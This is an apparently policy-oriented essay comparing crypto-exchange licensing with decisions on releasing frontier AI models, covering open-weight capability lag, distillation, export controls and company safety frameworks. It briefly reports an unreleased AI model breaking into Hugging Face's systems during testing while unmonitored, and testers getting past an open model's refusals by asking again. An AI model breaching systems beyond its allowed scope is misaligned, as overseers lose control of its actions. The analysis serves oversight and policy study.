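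China has tried outright bans, closing its exchanges in 2017 and declaring all crypto transactions illegal in 2021. Its central bank said in 2018 that the yuan's share of world bitcoin trading had dropped from over 90 percent to under 1 percent. Much of that fall came before the exchanges closed, when they began charging fees in January 2017 and traders stopped passing the same coins back and forth for free. The figure also omits trades that Chinese people make in other currencies. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Binance's users in China had traded $90 billion in one month. Binance replied that its website was blocked there.

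Bitcoin mining, in which computers compete to process transactions for a reward, left clearer traces. Cambridge University researchers estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from over 40 percent in spring 2021 to zero that summer, after the government banned it, then recovered to about 20 percent in September. They suspected that miners had been hiding their location. If so, mining in China never stopped completely, but roughly half of the country's share went elsewhere and stayed there.

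New York's rules mainly drove out companies. After the state introduced a demanding crypto licence, the BitLicense, in 2015, at least ten companies stopped serving it, including the exchange Kraken. Critics saw this as proof that the rules were too strict. But FTX US never served New Yorkers either, so those who obeyed the rules had no money on that exchange when it failed. Nobody knows how many New Yorkers got around the rules by claiming to live in another state.

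### Europe's deadline

The European Union replaced its members' separate rules with one regulation, Markets in Crypto-Assets (MiCA), under which a licence from one country is valid in all of them. Companies already operating under national rules had until 1 July 2026 to get one. By May, fewer than one in five of more than 1,200 registered companies had done so, according to Euronews' *New EU crypto rules could force hundreds of firms to exit* (2026). That figure gives a tiny broker the same weight as an exchange with millions of customers, so it doesn't show how much of the market was unlicensed. Large exchanges such as Coinbase and Kraken had held licences since 2025.

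Binance had not obtained a licence. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, had told unlicensed companies to stop accepting new customers immediately and to help existing ones only to sell, transfer or close their positions. ESMA (2026) also reminded licensed companies that they may not give an unlicensed company custody of customers' coins. That rule prevents one way FTX or Gemini could have put a licensed company's customers at risk.

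Binance suspended services across the EU, and most customers who withdrew their money apparently did not take it to a licensed rival. Its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said that 70 percent had chosen self-custody, meaning a wallet they control themselves (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Binance Co-CEO Richard Teng Says 70% of EU Users Chose Self-Custody*). Binance benefits if strict licensing looks futile, and a transfer to a private wallet doesn't show where the coins go afterwards. Even if Teng's figure is right, it doesn't necessarily mean that licensing failed. ESMA itself had suggested private wallets as one option, and customers who hold their own coins can't lose them in an exchange collapse like FTX's, though they can still lose the password.

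The suspension was also incomplete. *Binance Is Reportedly Onboarding European Users* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in August, Binance was still letting people in EU countries open and verify accounts. Euronews' *EU watchdogs question Binance over unlicensed European operations* (2026) reports that by October, regulators were questioning its use of a narrow exemption in MiCA, which lets a foreign company serve a European who approaches it entirely on their own initiative. This exemption makes sense for a small foreign broker, but the world's largest exchange is so well known that customers will approach it without any advertising. Binance said it was working towards authorisation. ESMA said enforcement was up to national authorities, so a company serving all 27 countries may face 27 regulators, each of which can hope that another will act.

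### America brings the offshore market home

American regulators have been moving in the opposite direction by licensing products that used to exist mainly offshore. After approving bitcoin perpetuals in May 2026, the CFTC cleared the way in November for perpetuals on individual company shares, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Chairman Selig Clears Path for Equity Perpetual Futures Trading* (2026). That month it also approved the first blockchain-based derivatives exchanges, for Backpack and tZERO. The agency was opening this market through staff action instead of legislation, according to *CFTC clears blockchain derivatives exchanges in blitz* (Halvorsen, 2026). A later chairman could therefore reverse much of it without asking Congress.

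Selig said that any platform offering derivatives to ordinary American customers must either register or work through a licensed exchange, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Says Retail Derivatives Platforms Need Licenses or Partners* (2026). *CFTC chair outlines two paths for Hyperliquid’s US entry* (Stephanie, 2026) reports that he ruled out a special exemption for Hyperliquid, a large exchange that runs on its own blockchain. The partner route is a concern because it could leave the CFTC with no more view of Hyperliquid's own operations than it had of FTX.com's.

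By November Selig was also giving other reasons for approval. Srinivasan (2026), in *CFTC's Selig defends perps as competition with incumbents grows*, reports his argument that perpetuals would challenge exchanges that had enjoyed a near-monopoly, cut trading costs and give traders more choice. These may be good reasons, but they are separate from the oversight argument, under which any harm from extra trading must count against approval.

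Segregation would not prevent most of this harm, because it protects customers from the exchange but not from the risks of the product. Offshore exchanges have offered leverage of 100 to one, at which a price fall of about 1 percent wipes out a customer who bet on a rise. Over about a day on 10 and 11 October 2025, exchanges automatically closed more than $19 billion of leveraged crypto positions, as even an honest exchange would have done.

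Suppose that for every $100 they deposit offshore, traders lose $8 a year to bad trades and $2 to theft and failed exchanges. If a licence eliminates only the theft and failures, the harm ratio is 80 percent, so approval reduces harm only if more than 80 percent of licensed trading would otherwise have happened offshore. If the licence also limits leverage enough to halve the trading losses, the ratio falls to 40 percent. In this example, the leverage limit prevents more losses than the safeguards against theft and failure, but it is also the condition most likely to keep traders offshore.

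FTX wanted the CFTC to let LedgerX offer leveraged trading directly to the public, with software that would close losing positions automatically at any hour. Terry Duffy of CME, who opposed the bitcoin approval, raised a related objection in 2022, when he told Congress that FTX's plan threatened market stability. Duffy had a stake in the outcome because FTX also threatened CME's business, but the plan would have removed one of the limits that kept LedgerX safe. FTX withdrew the plan when the company collapsed.

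Congress may give the CFTC more authority over ordinary crypto trading. The Crypto Council for Innovation's *How Clarity Act Would Have Protected Americans from FTX* (2026) lists what the Clarity Act, a bill the House passed in July 2025, would have required of FTX. The requirements include segregation of customer funds, an independent custodian, limits on conflicts of interest with its trading desk and regular CFTC examinations. The council represents the crypto industry, but these requirements are sensible and might well have exposed the problems at FTX US. They would have done much less about FTX.com, because nearly all its customers lived outside the United States and the exchange could have stayed outside too.

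### Signs that a licence controls the operator

A regulator should first find out how much of the firm the licence covers. FTX and Binance each had companies that a regulator could see and others that it couldn't, with the same people in charge of both. Supervising the entire group is the surest remedy. Otherwise the licensed arm must be able to survive without the rest, as LedgerX and FTX Japan did, which means keeping its own assets, records and capital where the parent company can't reach them. This protects only the licensed arm's customers, so it isn't enough if the regulator is also worried about what the group might do to everyone else.

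The regulator also has to be able to find a breach and stop it. During the collapse, the CFTC was in almost daily contact with LedgerX and with the separate companies that held its customers' assets, so it didn't have to rely on LedgerX's word. Japan's regulator could order FTX Japan to keep its assets in the country before anyone moved them. The Bahamian regulator could also freeze assets, but did so only after the money had gone. Such powers are more reliable if the regulator would notice a problem quickly and has halted a large company before.

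Finally, the operator must expect to lose more than it gains by breaking the conditions. Binance made about $1.6 billion from its American users and paid $4.3 billion in penalties, so a company that cared only about money would still have broken the law if it thought the chance of punishment was below 37 percent. Losing the licence adds little to the penalty if the licensed arm is small, and Binance.US was tiny compared with the main exchange. A licence to serve the whole EU is worth much more, provided that companies without one lose their European customers.

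Penalties also do little to deter a company that is close to failure. Once Alameda had lost billions of dollars of customers' money, confessing would have ruined FTX, while continuing might have saved it, so a larger fine would have changed nothing. Only someone who checked earlier whether FTX still held its customers' coins could have stopped it.

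## Finding how close the alternatives to a frontier model are

Offshore crypto exchanges were already busy when the CFTC approved an American bitcoin perpetual, but a new frontier model often has no equal when its developer finishes it. Anyone who says that people will get the same thing elsewhere is therefore predicting when an equal will arrive. The capability lag is the time between a frontier model's release and the arrival of an outside model that can do the same. For an American regulator, the most important outside models are Chinese ones with open weights.

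### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that model. The average gap was four months. An earlier calculation, covering January 2023 to October 2025, gave three months.

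Epoch AI used a lenient test for whether an open model had caught up with a closed one. It recalculated its index many times from random samples of the scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, shows how the stricter test works. It scored 151.6, which beat GPT-5 (150.0) but not Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released on 18 November 2025. So Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on the day it was released. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and Epoch AI's average includes those added days.

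The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that didn't all take the same tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from the previous December. Two months before that assessment, CAISI had found another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind.

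Other estimates use different tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the gap from an index by the company Artificial Analysis. Two more estimates cover only hacking. One is in the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the other is an October estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source | Open-weight model | Abilities | Lag |
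|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best on each day, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can train their models on material that resembles a public benchmark, but not one they have never seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. CAISI also found a larger gap on a private test. GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 on a public set of hard science questions. On CAISI's own unpublished software test, they scored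 42 and 78.

Developers' own claims need the same caution. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would put it at most two months behind, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished software test. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worse in CAISI's private testing than its developer's report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Six months is a reasonable working estimate of the general lag, and eight or more is plausible for tasks the developers couldn't prepare for.

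### Why the lag on dangerous abilities can differ

An average over many benchmarks includes some on which every good model gets nearly full marks. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5 percent. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. A regulator worried about cyberattacks learns little from the mathematics scores.

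The worst attacks may also require an ability that a model either has or lacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American testers gave Moonshot's next model 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target's machine. The strongest closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 achieved it for none, although its overall score of 32 percent sounds much closer to the frontier.

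The same testers had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished in six and seven. An attacker could make up for poor reliability by trying again. If attempts are independent, 12 tries at a 10 percent chance give about the same odds of at least one success as a single try at 70 percent. But the simulated network had no defenders, and 11 failures on a real one might well set off an alarm. Retrying also doesn't help if the model can't perform a necessary step at all.

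Past lags are a poor guide after a sudden advance. UK AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking ability, and that the two it tested in 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind. It warned that these lags don't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Kimi K3, released three months later, still fell well short of them.

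The measured lag also depends on when American developers release their models. Suppose a Chinese company will match an American model in September whatever happens. The lag is six months if the American developer releases the model in March, but three months if a review delays the release until June, though the Chinese company has worked no faster. Epoch AI notes that developers don't always release their most capable models, which makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

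Safeguards are a reason to think open models are more dangerous than a general index implies, whereas the complications so far mostly suggest they are less dangerous. Both governments switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, but often doesn't need to. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks in ten tests, and UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. A criminal may therefore get more help from an open model than from a closed one that is six months ahead but refuses the request.

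Price also matters, because for crimes that need only modest skill and many attempts, the cheapest model may be the most dangerous. At advertised prices, one of UK AISI's long attack simulations cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A regulator needs to know the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what the alternatives already make possible. For a closed model, that depends on how far the model is ahead of the alternatives and how well its safeguards hold. A model eight months ahead with excellent safeguards might add less risk than a model two months ahead with poor safeguards.

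These evaluations don't estimate the lag for biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

### Few makers, unlimited copies

Training a model close to the frontier takes a large team and thousands of scarce chips, so few companies can do it. A government that wants to slow the supply of such models can therefore focus on a small number of places. This is rarely true of gambling or drugs, because an illegal bookmaker needs only some cash and a phone, and a drug dealer needs even less.

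Chips seem to matter more for building the leading model than for catching up to it. According to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing used for GPT-5, and Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5 was released. The estimate of GPT-5's computing is speculative, but even if it were several times too high, Moonshot would still have used less. Tighter chip limits could still slow followers down.

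The United States has just tightened its chip export controls. Chinese developers could previously use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed an American licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A complete loss is the extreme case, because the rule requires licences but doesn't ban the trade.

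Suppose each new model from one company is four months behind the frontier when it appears. If the company releases a model every six months, the lag grows from 4 to 10 months before the next release and averages 7. If it releases one every twelve months, the lag grows from 4 to 16 months and averages 10. If Moonshot were the only supplier, this slower schedule would gain a lot of time. But CAISI had already noted in its November 2025 evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the open-weight frontier.

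A single published model can supply everyone. If five companies each have a 30 percent chance of publishing an equivalent model within six months, and their decisions are independent, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one will. Stopping two of them lowers that chance only to 66 percent. To hold back the supply for long, a government has to influence nearly every company that could produce such a model.

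Once a developer releases a model's weights, users no longer depend much on the developer. Nobody can recall the weights, and a copy never runs out. Illegal gambling and drugs are easier to disrupt because police can arrest a bookmaker and a drug user has to keep buying. The remaining obstacle is the hardware to run the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's data-centre chips, which most people would have to rent, so cloud companies could refuse some dangerous customers. This obstacle is temporary, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year.

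### Copying a rival's answers

Chinese developers can also learn from American models directly. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This lets the developer skip much of the research and trial and error that produced the stronger model.

In November 2026, the chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a joint report on Chinese models. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and said that American firms were helping to supply training data. The chairs want penalties for illicit copying, so they have some reason to emphasise it, and nobody has shown how long the lag behind American models would be without it. According to the Trivium China Podcast, US Treasury Secretary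 Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions after Kimi K3 came out.

If distillation is as important as the chairs believe, it weakens the oversight argument, which assumes that the regulator's decision doesn't affect outside supply. Suppose a Chinese company needs ten months to match an American model without access to it, but only six if it can query the model. Approving the American model then brings the outside version forward by four months, and any harm from those four months counts against approval. Casino licensing differs in this respect, because opening a licensed casino doesn't help an illegal one in this way.

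Distillation works only on a model that the copier can use. Limiting a release to trusted customers at first makes copying harder. A developer that runs its own model can also watch for suspicious accounts and close them, but it can't take back the answers already collected through them.

### Signs that Beijing may restrict the supply

The companies behind the leading open models are mostly Chinese, so one decision by the Chinese government could affect most of them. In the example of five companies with a 30 percent chance each of releasing an equivalent model, the chance of at least one release is 83 percent if they decide independently. If they all need the same official's approval, which has a 30 percent chance, and all would publish once they had it, the chance falls to 30 percent.

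Beijing has considered using this power. In July 2026 it was discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Officials were worried about what models like Mythos could do. At about the same time, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that rules might soon change because open models were getting so close to the frontier.

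In a 16 October draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export controls. While the draft is under consideration, companies must register before they transfer any of these technologies abroad or license them for use there. Technology that is already public is exempt.

Two of the listed technologies also worry American regulators. According to Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. But a good general-purpose model can do both to some degree, and it isn't clear how officials would separate those abilities from the rest of the model.

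The controls look mild for now. A ministry spokesperson told Xie and Huang that open-source releases would get licences automatically, more or less as soon as a company files, and that foreign customers could keep using Chinese models online. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The same account told AI companies to carry on selling as usual, according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

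Even automatic approval is a requirement that the government could later make harder to meet. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi called for both openness and "security and controllability" in the same July speech. Webster thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance them. That also seems the best reading of the October draft, since it encourages open releases while setting up a way to stop them.

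Companies may also close their models for commercial reasons. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an online service, though many other Qwen models are free to download. The House chairs regard free distribution as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and say that the money-making phase has begun. An American regulator who assumes that open models will always be six months behind also assumes that these companies will keep giving away their best models.

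### Who would switch if a release were refused

If a regulator refused a new model, most ordinary users would keep using the last approved one. In June 2026, someone without access to the newest American model could still have used GPT-5.5, which was well ahead of GLM-5.2, so they had no reason to switch to a Chinese model for its ability. They would have had one only if the regulator kept refusing new models until the open ones overtook those already approved, which would take roughly half a year at the current lag.

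This adds a third group to the break-even test. Suppose a new model gets 100 units of use, of which 85 would otherwise have gone to its approved predecessor, 10 would have gone to a Chinese model, and 5 wouldn't have happened. If the predecessor does one unit of harm per use and the Chinese model does two, refusal causes 85 + 20 = 105 units of harm. Approval lowers total harm only if the new model does less than 1.05 units of harm per use. So the new model has to be nearly as safe as its predecessor, and the Chinese model has little effect on that threshold.

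Many firms have already switched to Chinese models, for reasons that a frontier release wouldn't change. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes firms using such models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

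The House chairs attribute this adoption to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing, so their use would not show up in sales figures, which is one reason the committees found adoption hard to track. Firms that chose a free model for routine work have little use for a more powerful and expensive one, so approving or refusing a frontier model is unlikely to change what they do.

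To win these firms back, American companies would have to offer cheap models that customers can download and adapt, as the chairs recommend. Nobody could recall those weights either. But a model that answers questions about holiday rentals doesn't need to be at the frontier, so American companies could compete for these customers with models well below the level at which a release becomes dangerous.

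Refusal could still cause lasting losses among firms that need the best model available. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, though it said it could switch away from most of the others. If such a firm builds its systems around an outside model during a long refusal, it may not return after approval.

Criminals choose differently because they value a supplier that won't monitor or refuse them. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reports that on 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. Some attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models, while others had bought access to AI models from illicit resellers. Approving a monitored American model displaces almost none of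 the first group's use, because those attackers wouldn't give up their open models for it. The second group could benefit from approval if resellers offer access to the new model.

The same agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. This suggests that open models have so far mostly made existing crimes easier. The agency's view is weaker evidence about a model at Mythos's level, which might enable attacks that few criminals could carry out before.

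Governments with strong AI industries or intelligence services depend least on an American release. China can use its own companies' models, including any they haven't published, so refusing the release does little to limit its abilities. A poorer government with few experts is more like a criminal group, since a model it can download may give it abilities it couldn't build itself. Refusal delays that government's access to those abilities until a comparable model is available to download.

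### Is a delay worth having?

People who think restriction is futile can argue that if an equivalent open model is coming within a year, refusing a licence burdens American users and only postpones the danger. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, argues that open models strengthen defence. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

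UK AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. Defenders who have the best closed models can look for weaknesses and fix them before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Suppose a new model would reveal 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and programmers can fix 150 a month. With a six-month lag, 100 flaws would remain when an equivalent open model arrives, but cutting the lag to four months would leave 400.

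A fix helps only after users have installed it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes had become public but before users had received them. The time gained is therefore worth most to organisations that use it to speed up their updates, because faster updates will keep helping them long after the lag has ended.

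The argument from preparation time supports a limited release better than a refusal. If nobody outside the developer can use a model, hospitals and software companies can't use it to find their own weaknesses, and most of the delay is wasted. Releasing it to everyone may let attackers start at the same time as these defenders, and it lets rivals begin copying the model's answers. Giving defenders access first avoids both problems, as long as they can keep others from using the model.

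Any such policy has to cover open models as well as closed ones. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for hacking risks covers certain closed models but so far leaves out open ones. Pre-release review matters most for open-weight models, because a regulator can't enforce conditions on them after release.

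## Reading the argument in company policies and AI bills

American law doesn't yet require developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model, so they mostly decide for themselves, under safety policies they wrote. Some of these policies contain a private version of the oversight argument. They let a company relax a safeguard, or release a model it would otherwise have held back, if a rival has already released something just as dangerous.

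### What a company may do when a rival moves first

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most explicit clause. The framework defines High and Critical levels for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model at the High level. If another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards for that ability. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's and share information to show that they are stricter. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

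A less prominent provision may matter more. Whenever OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's release could therefore lower the standard without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

It is also hard to confirm what a rival has done. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model of its own had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company that can misjudge its own model will find it even harder to judge a rival's safeguards from outside.

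OpenAI said at the time that it was rewriting the framework. It was still using the existing one on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking. The rivals clause covers Critical abilities too, so whether the rewrite keeps or changes it matters more than it would have in 2025.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

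The policy lets Anthropic defend a decision to go ahead with a marginal risk analysis, meaning an argument that its models pose relatively little risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument, it must explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors';
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
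- what benefits it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's chief executive, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must all approve the risk report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi sums up the excuse this rule guards against as "you should see the other guy".

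Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, which could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models, so these promises could soon apply.

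OpenAI and Anthropic treat uncertainty in opposite ways. OpenAI must confirm what a rival has done before it relaxes a safeguard, so the safeguard should stay if it can't tell. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence, so it may proceed when it can't tell whether it is ahead. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations applies. It makes a weaker commitment to strongly consider pausing in other cases. Its policy also doesn't define a significant lead in months, so people could disagree about whether a lead qualifies when estimates of the capability lag differ by a factor of two.

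Google DeepMind's position is less explicit. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case, a documented argument that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. The summary adds that Google DeepMind expects the full benefit of its security measures only if the rest of the industry adopts them. That could be a reason to relax the measures if others haven't adopted them, but it isn't permission to do so. The earlier version from February 2025 went further, warning that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little outside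 accountability. The public might therefore never learn that a rival's release had influenced a decision.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also from April 2026, sets its thresholds by how much a model would contribute to a catastrophe. The threshold rule contains no exception for rivals' releases. In the previous version, Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. That came close to such an exception, since a model that merely matched a rival's wouldn't be unique. But in that version Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and nothing could reduce the risk. In the corresponding sentence of the new framework, Meta promises only to take a set of listed measures.

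### Choosing the baseline

A policy with no clause on rivals can still account for them through its choice of baseline. Meta measures weapons risks by uplift, the extra help that a model gives an attacker. Uplift depends on the baseline, which is what Meta assumes the attacker already has.

Suppose a novice has a 1 percent chance of making a dangerous pathogen with the tools of 2021, a 5 percent chance with today's open-weight models and a 6 percent chance with a new model. The new model's uplift is five percentage points over the 2021 tools but only one over today's open-weight models. A company that measures uplift against today's tools therefore has a rivals clause in effect, even if its policy doesn't contain one.

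OpenAI and Anthropic both measure some risks against a fixed baseline, which rivals' new releases can't change. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules, OpenAI assesses whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

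The rules for accepting risk in OpenAI's governance framework also make no exception for what rivals do. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI won't deploy the model until it has reduced that risk. On this point, the document written for regulators is stricter than the voluntary one.

A fixed baseline becomes less informative over time. Eventually every competent model will give a novice much more help than the tools of 2021 did, even if it adds nothing to what anyone can already download. The threshold can still trigger safeguards, which are worth having on every model that strong, but it would be a bad rule for refusing releases because it would block harmless releases along with dangerous ones.

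### How small steps add up

Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision if nothing can be done about the rest of the risk. But over a series of decisions, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so many small increases can add up to a large risk that nobody approved.

Suppose the models now available create a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year. A regulator approves any release that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the risk from models already on the market. Two companies each release three models a year, and each model adds exactly 0.2 points.

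| | Annual risk | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first release | 0.1% | – | – |
| After 1 release | 0.3% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| After 6 releases | 1.3% | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |
| After 12 releases | 2.5% | 0.2 points | 2.4 points |

All twelve releases pass, and after two years the risk is 25 times its starting level. A single release that added 2.4 points would have failed. If the regulator had capped the total increase at one point above the original level, it would have approved five releases and refused the sixth.

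But the approvals may not have caused the whole increase. Suppose foreign open-weight models would have raised the risk to 1.5 percent over those two years even if the regulator had refused all twelve releases. Then the approvals account for only one percentage point of the 2.4-point increase. The regulator should therefore compare the risk of approving the whole series with the risk of refusing it. That comparison accounts for models available from elsewhere without letting the regulator use each approval to justify the next.

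A regulator shouldn't simply adopt a company's marginal risk analysis. Anthropic's definition refers to risks that other systems pose "unavoidably", which for Anthropic includes the risk from OpenAI's models, since Anthropic can't prevent it. A government that can refuse both companies a license should include in its baseline only the risks it can't remove, such as those from foreign models and weights people have already downloaded.

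Safeguards can ratchet too. Suppose a company's model fulfils 1 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's fulfils 10 percent. Under a condition like OpenAI's, the company could let its own rate rise to 8 percent and still be stricter than the rival. If each model receives 1,000 dangerous requests a month, the total fulfilled rises from 110 to 180, which should violate OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase. But if most attackers have already moved to the rival, so that the company receives 50 such requests and the rival 1,950, the total rises only from about 196 to 199, and the company could reasonably claim that relaxing its safeguards makes little difference. Whether OpenAI's clause allows the change therefore depends on which model attackers use, which is hard for any one company to know.

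If every developer adopted OpenAI's clause and followed it, standards could fall towards those of the least careful firm but no further, because that firm would have no laxer rival to cite. A new entrant with weaker safeguards would start the process again. Companies may also imitate each other's policies without waiting for a rival's release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, raises the worry that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

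### Does stopping alone make things worse?

Anthropic replies that a careful developer could leave the world less safe by stopping while others continue. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

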